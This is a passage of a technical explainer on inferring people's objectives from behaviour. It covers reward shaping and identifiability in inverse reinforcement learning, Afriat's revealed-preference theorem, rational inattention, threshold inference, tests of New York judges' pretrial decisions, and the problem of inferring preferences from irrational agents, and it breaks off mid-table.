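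We wrote the original numbers for someone who likes room 2, but they also describe someone who doesn't care about rooms and enjoys pressing "move" in room 1 and "stay" in room 2. We can build a reward like this for any policy by assigning 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

We can write down the whole identified set for this example. The policy is optimal exactly when the four rewards satisfy

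$$r(1,\text{stay})\le 0.1\,r(1,\text{move})+0.9\,r(2,\text{stay})$$

$$r(2,\text{move})\le 1.9\,r(2,\text{stay})-0.9\,r(1,\text{move})$$

These inequalities rule out some combinations, but they don't fix any of the four numbers or tie one exactly to another.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping, which adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses to separate rewards from values, is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state and change the rewards to

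$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a whole sequence of states, almost all the added terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\big[\beta\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

All plans that start in the same state gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Adding a constant *c* to all the rewards is the special case in which every state has the potential −*c*/(1 − β).

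Now give room 2 a potential of 10 and room 1 a potential of zero. The new rewards are:

- room 1, stay: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0
- room 1, move: 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 10
- room 2, stay: 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0
- room 2, move: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10

These look like the rewards of a different person, who gets nothing from being in room 2 but loves arriving there and hates leaving. The next table compares the action values *Q*, which also include all later rewards if the person acts optimally from then on.

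| Action | Original reward | Original *Q* | Shaped reward | Shaped *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, stay | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Room 1, move | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Room 2, stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Room 2, move | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |

With either set of rewards, moving is better by 1 in room 1 and staying is better by 1 in room 2.

The potential adds 9 to the person's reward for moving to room 2 and subtracts 10 in the next period. If the person stays in the room, it also adds another 9 in that period, for a net loss of 1, and subtracts 10 again a period later. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 10 in the next period is equivalent to losing 9 now. Each gain of 9 is therefore cancelled by the loss that follows it, so the potential gives the person no reason to change plans.

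That depends on later losses cancelling the extra reward. Suppose we swap the effects of the two buttons in room 1, so that "stay" leads to room 2 and "move" keeps the person in room 1, but leave both reward tables unchanged. Under the original rewards, pressing "move" in room 1 gives a reward of 1 every time, so both rooms are worth 10. Under the shaped rewards, pressing it gives 10 every time and no later loss cancels the extra reward, so room 1 is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

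| Action after the swap | *Q* with the original rewards | *Q* with the shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1, stay (leads to room 2) | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 80 = 72 |
| Room 1, move (remains in room 1) | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100 |
| Room 2, stay | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 80 = 72 |
| Room 2, move | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80 |

The two tables now differ for room 2, where the person should stay under the original rewards but leave under the shaped rewards. We could not have predicted which to expect from anything the person did before the swap.

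The disagreement arises because we attached the rewards to the buttons. If we had attached both the reward and the potential to the room where the person ends up, and recalculated the tables after the swap, they would have agreed again. Cao and colleagues point out that Ng and co-workers proved in 1999 that shaping defined in terms of the next state leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every Markov decision process. But a table of rewards for states and actions already includes the effect of the old transition probabilities, and we can't tell from behaviour which part to recalculate.

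### Someone who follows the softmax model

A person who sometimes takes the second-best action reveals more about their objective than one who always takes the best, because how often they take each action depends on how much better or worse it is than the others. If all rewards were equal, someone following the softmax model would press the buttons at random, so a constant reward no longer explains a clear preference for room 2. Rescaling the rewards also changes the choice probabilities, unless we rescale the noise σ along with them.

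Shaping still leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, however, as Kang shows in a short proof. In our notation, shaping lowers every action value in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), and the softmax formula depends only on the differences between action values within a state. With σ = 1, the person in our example presses the better button 73% of the time in both rooms, whichever of the two reward tables we use.

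We can count how much freedom is left. A reward function has |*S*| × |*A*| numbers, one for each action in each state. A policy has only |*S*| × (|*A*| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. The difference is |*S*|, or one free number per state. In the two rooms, we know two probabilities and want four rewards, so two numbers are free. In the model with 100 million states, the rewards would have 100 million free numbers, however long the log was.

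One solution requires no estimation beyond the policy itself. With σ = 1, set

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

This reward fits any softmax policy perfectly. To prove it, guess that the value *V* of every state is zero. The future then adds nothing to any action, so *Q*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a* | *s*). Putting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp\{\log\pi(a\mid s)\}=\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\log 1=0$$

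which agrees with the guess. The equation has only one solution when β is below 1, so this is it. The policy for this reward is exp{*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)}, which is π(*a* | *s*) again.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this reward "myopic", because someone who had it could ignore the future entirely. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, buying the £20 weekly pass is better for the commuter by about 48p, so with σ at £1 the commuter buys it on 62% of Mondays. The log-policy reward is log 0.62 = −0.48 for buying and log 0.38 = −0.96 for not buying. For the rest of the week, when the commuter has nothing to decide, it is log 1 = 0. Someone with this reward would be indifferent to bus fares and like buying passes for their own sake, by an amount equivalent to 48p, but would buy them exactly as often as the commuter who plans ahead.

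### The complete set of rewards that fit

Cao and colleagues' main theorem describes every reward function that fits a given softmax policy. Fix a policy π that takes every action with positive probability, a discount factor β from 0 up to but not including 1, and the transition probabilities. Then choose any function *v* that gives a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function produces the policy π and makes *v*(*s*) the value of each state:

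$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The argument for the log-policy reward works here too. If the value of each state is *v*(*s*), the action value is σ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*). The soft Bellman equation then returns *v*(*s*), because the probabilities add up to 1. Conversely, we can solve for the reward from the policy and the state values, so each choice of *v* gives only one reward.

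The log-policy reward is the case where *v* is zero everywhere, and every other solution is a shaped version of it, with potential −*v*. So two reward functions lead to the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by a shaping. According to Kang, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. The free numbers we counted are the values of the states. A policy shows how the actions in a state compare, but not how good the state itself is.

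In 2026 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones, such as the possible positions and speeds of a car, for problems that end at a fixed time. Rewards that lead to the same behaviour can still differ by a shaping and in situations that have zero probability of arising. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, behaviour does not determine the weights uniquely when some combination of the features is a shaping.

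In a one-off decision, shaping adds the same number to every option. Our estimate that a minute was worth 6.1p to the commuter depended on fixing the weight on a pound at −1. If we raise that weight by 0.5 and the weight on a minute by 0.1, both routes gain 5.5 and the choice probabilities don't change. With these weights, the commuter cares half as much about money and slightly enjoys travelling.

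### Beliefs, desires and patience

So far we have assumed that we know what the person expects to happen. Often we don't, and different beliefs can have the same effect on behaviour as different desires.

Suppose that carrying an umbrella is a nuisance that lowers a person's utility by 1. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 0.2 and would lose 10 by getting wet expects to lose 2 without an umbrella. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.5 and would lose 4 also expects to lose 2, so both take the umbrella. Even in the softmax model, where we could infer the expected loss of 2 from how often each person takes the umbrella, we couldn't work out the probability of rain and the loss from getting wet separately.

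The difference appears when beliefs change. If a forecaster they both trust puts the chance of rain at 0.2, the first person still expects to lose 2 without the umbrella and takes it. The second now expects to lose only 0.8 and leaves it at home. An analyst who had assumed that everyone believed the true probability of 0.2 would have inferred a loss of 10 for the second person and expected the forecast to make no difference.

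The same trade-off exists in any Markov decision process. Cao and colleagues' formula has a solution for every set of transition probabilities, so an analyst who is wrong about the person's beliefs still gets a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. The mistake about beliefs becomes an error in the reward, which the analyst can't detect from the fit.

The formula also works for every discount factor. Suppose we know the prices facing the commuter who buys a pass on 62% of Mondays, but not the discount factor or how much the commuter likes or dislikes having a pass. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the prices alone explain the behaviour. With a factor of 0.8, the savings no longer cover the price, so the commuter must value the convenience of the pass at £3.67. Without discounting, the savings are worth £25, so the commuter must consider having the pass a nuisance equivalent to losing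 £4.52. In all three cases, the commuter buys passes equally often. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions or other information. Analysts in economics also often choose a discount factor before they estimate anything else.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour in the same environment can ignore this ambiguity, since every reward in the identified set implies the same policy. The ambiguity also doesn't affect comparisons between policies from the same starting point, because shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. In room 2, always staying is worth 10 and always moving is worth 4.74 under the original rewards, compared with 0 and −5.26 under the shaped rewards. Always moving is worse by 5.26 in both cases.

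If we know that the person follows the softmax model, we can use the log-policy reward to calculate the same difference from the observed choice probabilities. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this works in general, so we can tell how much better one policy is than another without knowing the true reward. They warn that the result holds only for the transition probabilities and discount factor behind the observed behaviour.

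Economists usually want to predict what would happen if something changed. They call this prediction a *counterfactual*, and it is identified if every reward that fits the data gives the same prediction. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out when counterfactuals are identified for almost any change to the model, assuming a known discount factor.

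| Change | Do all the rewards that fit predict the same behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to the reward for an action | Yes |
| Removing an action | Yes, though removing states along with it can add conditions |
| Changing the transition probabilities | Generally not |
| Changing a reward by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| Giving one group the rewards of another | Only in special cases |

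We can see why from two rewards that differ by a shaping. If we add the same amount to both, they still differ by the same shaping. If we remove an action, the shaping still holds for the remaining actions. If we change the transition probabilities, the two rewards may no longer differ by a shaping, because the original shaping depends on the old probabilities, as the two rooms showed. The same can happen if we cut the cost of one action by 20%, because we also cut that action's part of the shaping by 20% but leave the rest unchanged.

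The weekly pass shows how large the difference can be. If the daily fare falls from £5 to £4, the commuter who plans ahead will buy the pass on only 2.6% of Mondays. The log-policy reward gives the same answer, even though it describes someone who doesn't care about fares, because we know that travelling without a pass has become £1 a day better and can add that to either reward. If the bus company instead keeps its prices but makes the pass expire on Wednesday evening, the transitions change, because a commuter who bought a pass no longer has one on Thursday. The commuter who plans ahead will then buy it on only about 0.2% of Mondays, but the log-policy reward still predicts 62%.

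Welfare is harder to predict than behaviour. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that we can't identify a change in welfare unless we can identify the change in behaviour, and that even this may not be enough. Suppose we remove the buttons from both rooms and want to know whether it is better to be shut in room 2 than in room 1. We can predict behaviour perfectly because there are no choices left to make. But room 2 is better by 10 under the original rewards, while the two rooms are equally good under the shaped rewards.

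### What this has meant for real forecasts

Studies of firms entering and leaving a market often depend on numbers that nobody has observed. A firm pays an entry cost, then a fixed cost in every period, and may receive a scrap value when it leaves. Records of these amounts are rare, so researchers usually set one of them to zero to get a single estimate. The estimated model then fits past entry and exit as well as the true one.

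Kalouptsidi and colleagues used a numerical example to test how this affects a forecast. If researchers wrongly set fixed costs to zero, staying in the market looks very profitable. The estimated entry cost then has to be high to explain why more firms don't enter, and the estimated scrap value has to be high too. A subsidy that pays a percentage of the entry cost therefore appears far more generous than it is, and the model exaggerates how much entry, exit and welfare will change. If researchers wrongly set the scrap value to zero instead, the estimated entry cost is too low or even negative, and the model can get the direction of the effect wrong.

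Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested the problem on real data about American farmland. The economist Paul Scott had estimated a model of how landowners decide whether to plant crops, and had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. They used farmland resale prices to measure the value of holding land in each state, which choices alone don't reveal. With these prices, they could reject Scott's restrictions. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted different, and sometimes opposite, responses to a rise in the cost of replanting crops, which resembles a tax on fertiliser. The resale prices are useful only if the researchers' assumptions about the land market are right. Still, the example shows that a wrong reward function can produce a correct forecast, and that it is possible to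 work out beforehand which forecasts are at risk.

Some published forecasts are safer than the table suggests. Many studies predict what would happen if a market became more volatile, which is a change in the transition probabilities. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that most of these forecasts are identified if we accept the reward formulas that the studies assumed, but this helps only if those formulas are correct. Forecasts about one-off choices are also safer, because they don't depend on how people value future states.

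When the data don't determine a forecast, an analyst can report the range of forecasts consistent with the data. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) developed a way to calculate such ranges under mild assumptions, such as positive entry costs and profits that rise with demand. They applied it to a 2007 study by Das, Roberts and Tybout, which compared three ways for a government to encourage exports. The 2007 study found that subsidies on export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidies on entry costs the lowest.

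The ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but it still requires the scrap value to be the same in every state. If it varies, subsidies on entry costs could be the best of the three. The assumption isn't safe in every industry, since Kalouptsidi's earlier work on shipping found that scrap values varied dramatically with conditions.

### When other people are part of the environment

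In a game, the other players' behaviour is part of each player's environment, so a change in that behaviour can have the same effect as swapping the buttons. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds according to the softmax model. They ask whether the leader can learn enough about the follower's reward to choose a good policy. They mention two other 2026 papers, by Freihaut and Ramponi and by Barbara and colleagues, that describe the sets of rewards compatible with observed play.

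One of their examples is a ranger who wants to deter a poacher. Suppose the ranger patrols the northern part of a reserve on half of all days, chosen at random. One possible poacher earns 4 in the north whether or not the ranger is there. Another earns 8 when the ranger is away and nothing otherwise. Both earn an average of 4 there, so they go north equally often.

If the ranger starts patrolling the north every day, the first poacher will carry on as before, but the second will expect to earn nothing there. A ranger who can't tell them apart doesn't know whether the extra patrols are worthwhile. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, even with unlimited data, a leader who has watched the follower respond to only one policy cannot be confident of getting close to the best result, whichever policy that was. Trying several policies can help, as can observing a person in several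 environments or knowing the reward for one action in every state.

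## What can be learned without choosing a form for the utility function?

In most of the examples so far, we estimated the objective by fixing its form in advance, for instance as a weighted sum of pounds and minutes. We can also ask whether any utility function could explain a person's choices. If none could, one of our assumptions about the person is wrong. Otherwise, we can look for conclusions that hold for every utility function that explains the choices.

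Without restrictions, some utility function can explain any set of choices, because a person who is completely indifferent could choose anything, as in the two-room example. Economists exclude this case by assuming *local nonsatiation*, which means that some small change to any basket of goods would make the person better off.

### Afriat's theorem

Suppose apples cost £1 and bananas cost £2, and a shopper buys one apple and two bananas for £5. Later the prices swap, and the shopper buys two apples and one banana, again for £5. On each trip, the other basket would have cost only £4.

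No locally nonsatiated utility function fits these purchases. If the shopper had liked two apples and one banana at least as much on the first trip, some basket very close to that one would have been better still and would have cost less than £5. So the shopper must strictly prefer one apple and two bananas. The same argument applied to the second trip shows the opposite strict preference.

If we swap the two purchases, the contradiction disappears. The shopper now buys two apples and one banana when apples are cheap, and one apple and two bananas when bananas are cheap. Each time, the chosen basket costs £4 and the other would have cost £5. One utility function that fits is the number of apples multiplied by the number of bananas, since a shopper with £4 who maximised it would buy these baskets.

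In 1967 Sydney Afriat extended this reasoning to any number of goods and shopping trips. On trip *t*, the shopper faces prices *p*ₜ and buys basket *x*ₜ, spending *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ. *x*ₜ is *directly revealed preferred* to *x*ₛ if *x*ₛ would have cost no more than *x*ₜ on trip *t*, and strictly so if it would have cost less. One basket is *revealed preferred* to another if a chain of direct preferences leads from the first to the second. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) requires that if *x*ₜ is revealed preferred to *x*ₛ, then *x*ₛ is not strictly directly revealed preferred to *x*ₜ.

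According to Afriat's theorem, the following statements about a finite record are either all true or all false:

1. Some locally nonsatiated utility function fits the record.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers *U*ₜ and λₜ > 0 such that, for every pair of trips,

$$U_s \le U_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)$$

4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the record.

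We can interpret *U*ₜ as the utility of the basket and λₜ as the extra utility from another pound, as *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) explains. For the inconsistent shopper, the third statement requires *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ − λ₁ and *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ − λ₂. Adding these gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible when both are positive. For the consistent shopper, it requires only *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ + λ₁ and *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ + λ₂, so we could set both utilities to zero and both λs to 1. From any numbers that work, we can build a utility function that fits:

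$$u(x)=\min_t\big\{U_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x-x_t)\big\}$$

The theorem also limits what we can learn from shopping records. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) points out that a record can't rule out a concave utility function, meaning one with diminishing returns, unless it rules out all locally nonsatiated preferences.

We also can't always tell which of two baskets the shopper likes better. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes that all locally nonsatiated utility functions that fit the purchases rank one purchased basket at least as high as another if and only if the first is revealed preferred to the second. Neither of our consistent shopper's baskets is revealed preferred to the other. Multiplying the number of apples by the number of bananas gives a utility function that fits and ranks the baskets equally, but some other functions that fit rank the first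 basket higher, and some the second.

### How hard is the test to pass?

A shopper can violate GARP only if some of their budget lines cross. If someone's income rises every year while prices stay the same, and they spend all of it, they could never have afforded a later basket in an earlier year, so they will satisfy GARP whatever they buy.

Even when budgets cross, a shopper who chooses at random can easily pass the test. Suppose a shopper has £5 on each of our two trips and picks a basket at random from those that cost exactly £5, with fractions of a fruit allowed. Each basket has a one in three chance of being affordable on the other trip. The shopper violates GARP only when both are, so they pass 89% of the time. If they have £9.50 on the second trip, the budgets barely cross and they pass 98% of the time. Passing on these two trips is therefore weak evidence that a shopper has an objective.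 We would need more trips, with prices that differ enough to give an aimless shopper many chances to fail.

Missing data can weaken the test further. *Price Heterogeneity as a Source of Heterogeneous Demand* (2022) cites Hal Varian's 1988 result that, when the analyst observes only some of the prices or purchases, there are cases where no record could violate GARP.

But a failure might be trivial. Afriat proposed measuring the size of a failure by how far we would have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradiction. Our inconsistent shopper spent £5 when the other basket cost £4, so we would have to shrink both budgets to 80%. If the other basket had cost £4.99, a reduction of 0.2% would have been enough.

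### When attention is costly

The shopper could read the prices, but people often must make an effort to learn what their choices will lead to. Someone who makes mistakes may have sensibly decided that looking more closely wasn't worth the effort. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) shows how to test whether the effort of getting information could explain a person's mistakes, without assuming how much effort that takes. In the main version, the analyst knows the payoffs and how likely each state of the world is, but not what the person noticed. The data are how often the person takes each action in each state.

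They use two conditions:

- *No improving action switches*: given how often each state occurs when the person takes an action, no other action would have paid more on average.
- *No improving attention cycles*: the person could not have earned more in total by using the information from one decision problem in another, and so on round a cycle.

In one of their examples, the person has to guess which of two equally likely states has occurred. If we put the payoffs in pounds, a correct guess in the high-stakes problem pays £10 in the first state and £20 in the second. In the low-stakes problem, it pays £10 in either state. A wrong guess always pays nothing. The person is right two thirds of the time when the stakes are high and three quarters when they are low.

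This earns an average of £10 in the first problem and £7.50 in the second, or £17.50 in total. If the person had swapped the levels of accuracy, they would have earned £11.25 and £6.67, or £17.92 in total. No cost of attention can explain these choices. The person went without the extra accuracy when it was worth £1.25, so it must cost at least that much. But they acquired it when it was worth only 83p, so it must cost no more than 83p.

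As with the shopper, swapping the choices makes them consistent. If the person is more accurate when the stakes are high, the extra accuracy must cost between 83p and £1.25, assuming more information never costs less. We can't find the cost more precisely from these choices.

Caplin and Dean prove that some cost of attention explains the data exactly when both conditions hold. As in Afriat's theorem, adding some natural assumptions, such as that paying no attention is free, does not change which data pass. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that the condition on attention cycles is a special case of GARP, which explains the resemblance.

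Behaviour can fail the test even when we don't know the utility function. Suppose there are two prizes. One action gives the first prize in state 1 and the second in state 2, and another does the reverse. With only these two actions available, a person always takes the same one, whatever the state. We then add a third action that always gives the first prize. The person now works out the state every time and uses the original two actions to get the first prize. This person evidently prefers the first prize and could have had it without learning the state, so attention must be free. But then the person had no reason to ignore the state when only the original two actions were available.

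*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, a 2026 paper by Caplin, Martin and colleagues, applies these conditions to earlier experiments. In one, 52 people judged whether 49 or 51 of the 100 balls on a screen were red. A correct answer gave them a chance of winning $40, and that chance varied from 5% to 95%. Their accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest chance to 75% at the highest, and the combined data passed both of Caplin and Dean's conditions. The data failed a stricter test for a fixed capacity for attention, which here requires accuracy to be the same at every level of reward. An analyst who treated the 33% error rate at the lowest chance as permanent would have predicted too many errors at higher stakes. In another experiment, however, people judged the size of an angle, rewards made little difference, and the data were compatible with a fixed capacity.

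### The threshold for acting

*Inverse decision theory* addresses the opposite problem, where the analyst knows what information the person had but not how much they cared about different mistakes. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses this problem with examples such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

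Let *q* be the probability that the patient is having one. We can scale the costs so that treating a healthy patient costs *c* and failing to treat a sick one costs 1 − *c*, both relative to the correct decision. Treatment has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*c*, and no treatment has an expected cost of *q*(1 − *c*). The doctor should treat when

$$(1-q)\,c\le q\,(1-c),\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q\ge c$$

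So the doctor starts treating patients when their probability of a heart attack reaches *c*. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of 12% or more, and nobody with a risk of 8% or less, has a threshold between the two, so for this doctor missing a heart attack is between 7.3 and 11.5 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. The same calculation gives the cut-off for a classifier trained with unequal costs for its two errors.

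We can infer preferences here because decision makers are uncertain, although one might expect uncertainty to make this harder. If doctors always knew whether a patient was having a heart attack, even doctors with very different priorities would make identical decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method could then estimate *c* to any useful precision, however many decisions we observed. In another of their examples, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, but people might disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result.

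They also work out how many decisions are enough. Let *p_c* be the density of cases near the threshold. To estimate *c* to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to observe

$$m\ge\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions. The reason is that the estimate is accurate if the record contains at least one case just above the threshold and one just below it. Each case has a chance of at least *p_c*ε of landing in either of these bands, so the chance that *m* cases all miss a given band is at most exp(−*m p_c*ε). If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, we need 185 decisions to find the threshold to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, we need 1,845.

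The method can also handle some kinds of poor decision-making. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them. If we know this, we can calculate each patient's risk from those two measurements alone and find the threshold as before. If we don't know which measurements the doctor uses, we generally need to observe many more decisions, and a further technical condition must hold. If we assume only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, we can't determine *c* exactly even with unlimited data.

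As with the umbrella, if we are wrong about what a person believes, we will also be wrong about how bad they consider each outcome. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose true risk of a heart attack is 10% or more, but thinks that a 10% risk is 20%. If we assume the doctor's estimates are accurate, we would infer that the doctor considers missing a heart attack nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment, when they consider it only four times as bad.

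### Do judges predict accurately?

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) develops a test for people whose preferences and information are both unknown. Its main application is to New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial and were supposed to base this decision on the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The test checks whether a judge's decisions could be optimal for someone with accurate beliefs about this risk, under any utility function in a broad class.

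Each utility function in the class assigns one loss to releasing someone who fails to appear and another to detaining someone who would have appeared. These losses can vary in any way between groups of defendants that the analyst specifies, such as defendants of different races. The judge can also have any amount of private information, for example from talking to the defendant.

With accurate beliefs, such a judge has a threshold for each group, and releases people below it and detains people above it. The average risk of the people released must then be no higher than the threshold, and the average risk of those detained must be no lower. This has to be true for every type of defendant in the group, so for each group *g* we need

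$$\max_d\,f_{\text{released}}(g,d)\;\le\;\min_d\,\bar f_{\text{detained}}(g,d)$$

Here *d* is a type of defendant within the group, *f* is the observed rate of failure to appear and *f̄* is the highest rate that detained defendants could have had. Suppose 40% of the high-risk defendants a judge released failed to appear, while at most 30% of the low-risk defendants the judge detained would have done so. No threshold fits these decisions, even if the judge had private information, because a judge who used that information well would not have produced these averages.

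We never see whether detained defendants would have appeared, so Rambachan finds *f̄* by comparing judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90% of a certain type of defendant, and 18% of all defendants of that type are released and fail to appear. Even if the 10% they detain would all have failed to appear, the overall failure rate could not exceed 28%. A stricter judge releases 60% of the same type, and 9% of all those defendants are released and fail to appear. Out of every 100, this judge detains 40, of whom at most 19 (28 minus 9), or 47.5%, would have failed to appear.

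Rambachan proves that two assumptions are essential. The first is an *exclusion restriction*: some recorded characteristics affect the judge's decision only through the risk. Without it, the judge could have a different threshold for every type of defendant, and almost any pattern of decisions could be explained this way. The second is an informative limit on what the missing outcomes could have been. Without it, we couldn't rule out that the judge knew every detained defendant would miss court.

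In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe the application in detail. They studied the 243,118 cases heard between November 2008 and November 2013 by the 25 judges with the largest caseloads. They trained a statistical model on defendants released by other judges and used it to sort defendants into ten levels of predicted risk. They then tested each judge separately, under four exclusion restrictions.

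| What can affect the judge's costs directly | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for testing many judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

In principle, allowing more characteristics to matter should make the test easier to pass. The figures in the last row are higher, presumably because Rambachan and Ludwig sorted defendants into different cells for each version.

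They conclude that at least five of these 25 judges (20%) made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. The others may have made mistakes that the test could not detect. In every case, the largest violations involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest levels of predicted risk. Where the estimates were informative, they showed that judges did not distinguish enough between the two extremes. New York changed its bail rules in 2019, so the results may not describe its judges today.

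### Omitted payoffs

A judge who fails this test might still predict perfectly but care about something missing from the model. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues called a closely related problem *omitted payoffs bias* in 2018, when they compared judges with an algorithm that predicted only some of the outcomes the judges might care about.

Suppose a judge detains parents of young children only if their risk of failing to appear in court is above 50%, and everyone else if their risk is above 25%. The record does not show who has children. Among defendants with high predicted risk, the judge releases mostly parents, 40% of whom fail to appear. Among those with low predicted risk, the judge detains a few people without children, 30% of whom would have failed to appear. The judge has followed both thresholds exactly, but looks mistaken to anyone who doesn't know which defendants have children.

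Rambachan and Ludwig say that family circumstances, for example, could mislead them. The problem arises if an unrecorded circumstance makes defendants more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to detain them, or if it makes defendants less likely to miss court and the judge more willing to detain them. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore describe their results as a joint test of the judge's predictions and the exclusion restriction.

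Judges may also worry about new crimes, so one version of the test let them put separate weights on missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime. At least 20% of judges still failed. Concern about crime is therefore less likely to explain the results, but this version doesn't account for anything the court never recorded.

Researchers can also base the exclusion restriction on what judges *should* consider. If the law says that a characteristic may matter only through the risk of missing court, a judge who fails the test is either predicting badly or giving that characteristic weight the law does not allow. The test can't distinguish between the two, but its result may be enough for a court administrator.

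### The price of generality

If we don't choose a form, we can predict the consistent shopper's next purchase less precisely. Suppose apples and bananas now both cost £1, and the shopper has £3. If we assume that utility is the number of apples times the number of bananas, we predict one and a half of each. If we assume only that the utility function is locally nonsatiated and that the shopper spends all the money, the most we can predict is that the shopper will buy between one and two apples.

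Both predictions use the same two purchases, so all the extra precision comes from the formula. The range still rules out some baskets, such as half an apple and two and a half bananas. Buying that basket would contradict the shopper's earlier choice of one apple and two bananas, because the new basket would have been cheaper then and the old one is affordable now. More trips with different prices could narrow the range.

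For a judge who passes Rambachan's test, we can also find a range for the judge's threshold. If the highest failure rate among released defendants is 30%, and the lowest upper limit on the failure rate among detained defendants is 45%, the threshold must lie between the two. For this judge, detaining someone unnecessarily is then between 0.43 and 0.82 times as bad as releasing someone who misses court.

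No utility function in the class fits a judge who fails, but identifying such judges can still be useful. Rambachan estimates that using a statistical rule for only their highest-risk and lowest-risk defendants would do at least as well as the judges did, however the two errors are weighted within the range he considered. Using the rule for all their defendants could do better or worse, depending on the weights. Neither result shows what the judge was trying to achieve. To infer that from decisions that no accurate judge would have made, we need some account of how the judge makes mistakes.

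## What if we do not know how rational the person is?

We usually have to infer both people's objectives and their mistakes from the same behaviour. A commuter who changes buses every morning when there is a direct bus might have overlooked it, or might like the bakery at the interchange.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can infer if we assume nothing about how rational a person is. They describe the person by two hidden parts. One is a reward function *r*. The other is a *planner* *f*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and limits. The policy we observe is the planner applied to the reward function:

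$$f(r)=\pi$$

Any pair (*f*, *r*) that satisfies this equation is *compatible* with the behaviour. In the standard methods, the analyst chooses a planner, such as perfect optimisation or the softmax model, and then looks for the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann leave both the planner and the reward function open. They also assume that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, including what the person would say if asked about their goals, so a lack of data can't be the problem.

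### Any reward function will fit

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *r*, there is a planner that turns *r* into π. A planner can be any rule that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so to prove this we can choose the rule that ignores the reward function and always returns π. For example, the commuter who takes the cheap, slow route might want to spend as much money as possible, but have a planner that returns "take the slow route" whatever they want.

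That planner is absurd, but the problem doesn't depend on absurd planners alone. To use Bayesian inference, we need the probability of the behaviour under each reward function, which is an average over planners:

$$P(\pi\mid r)=\sum_f P(\pi\mid r,f)\,P(f)$$

We can't calculate this without *P*(*f*), how plausible we think each planner is before we see any behaviour. In the earlier example, the commuter took the slow route eight times and the fast route twice, and we put the chance that a minute was worth 30p at only 0.1%. That assumed the commuter tends to choose the better route. Suppose we think it equally likely that their planner is reversed, so that they choose the worse route just as consistently.

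| Value of a minute | Probability if the commuter tends to choose the better route | Probability if the planner is as likely to be reversed |
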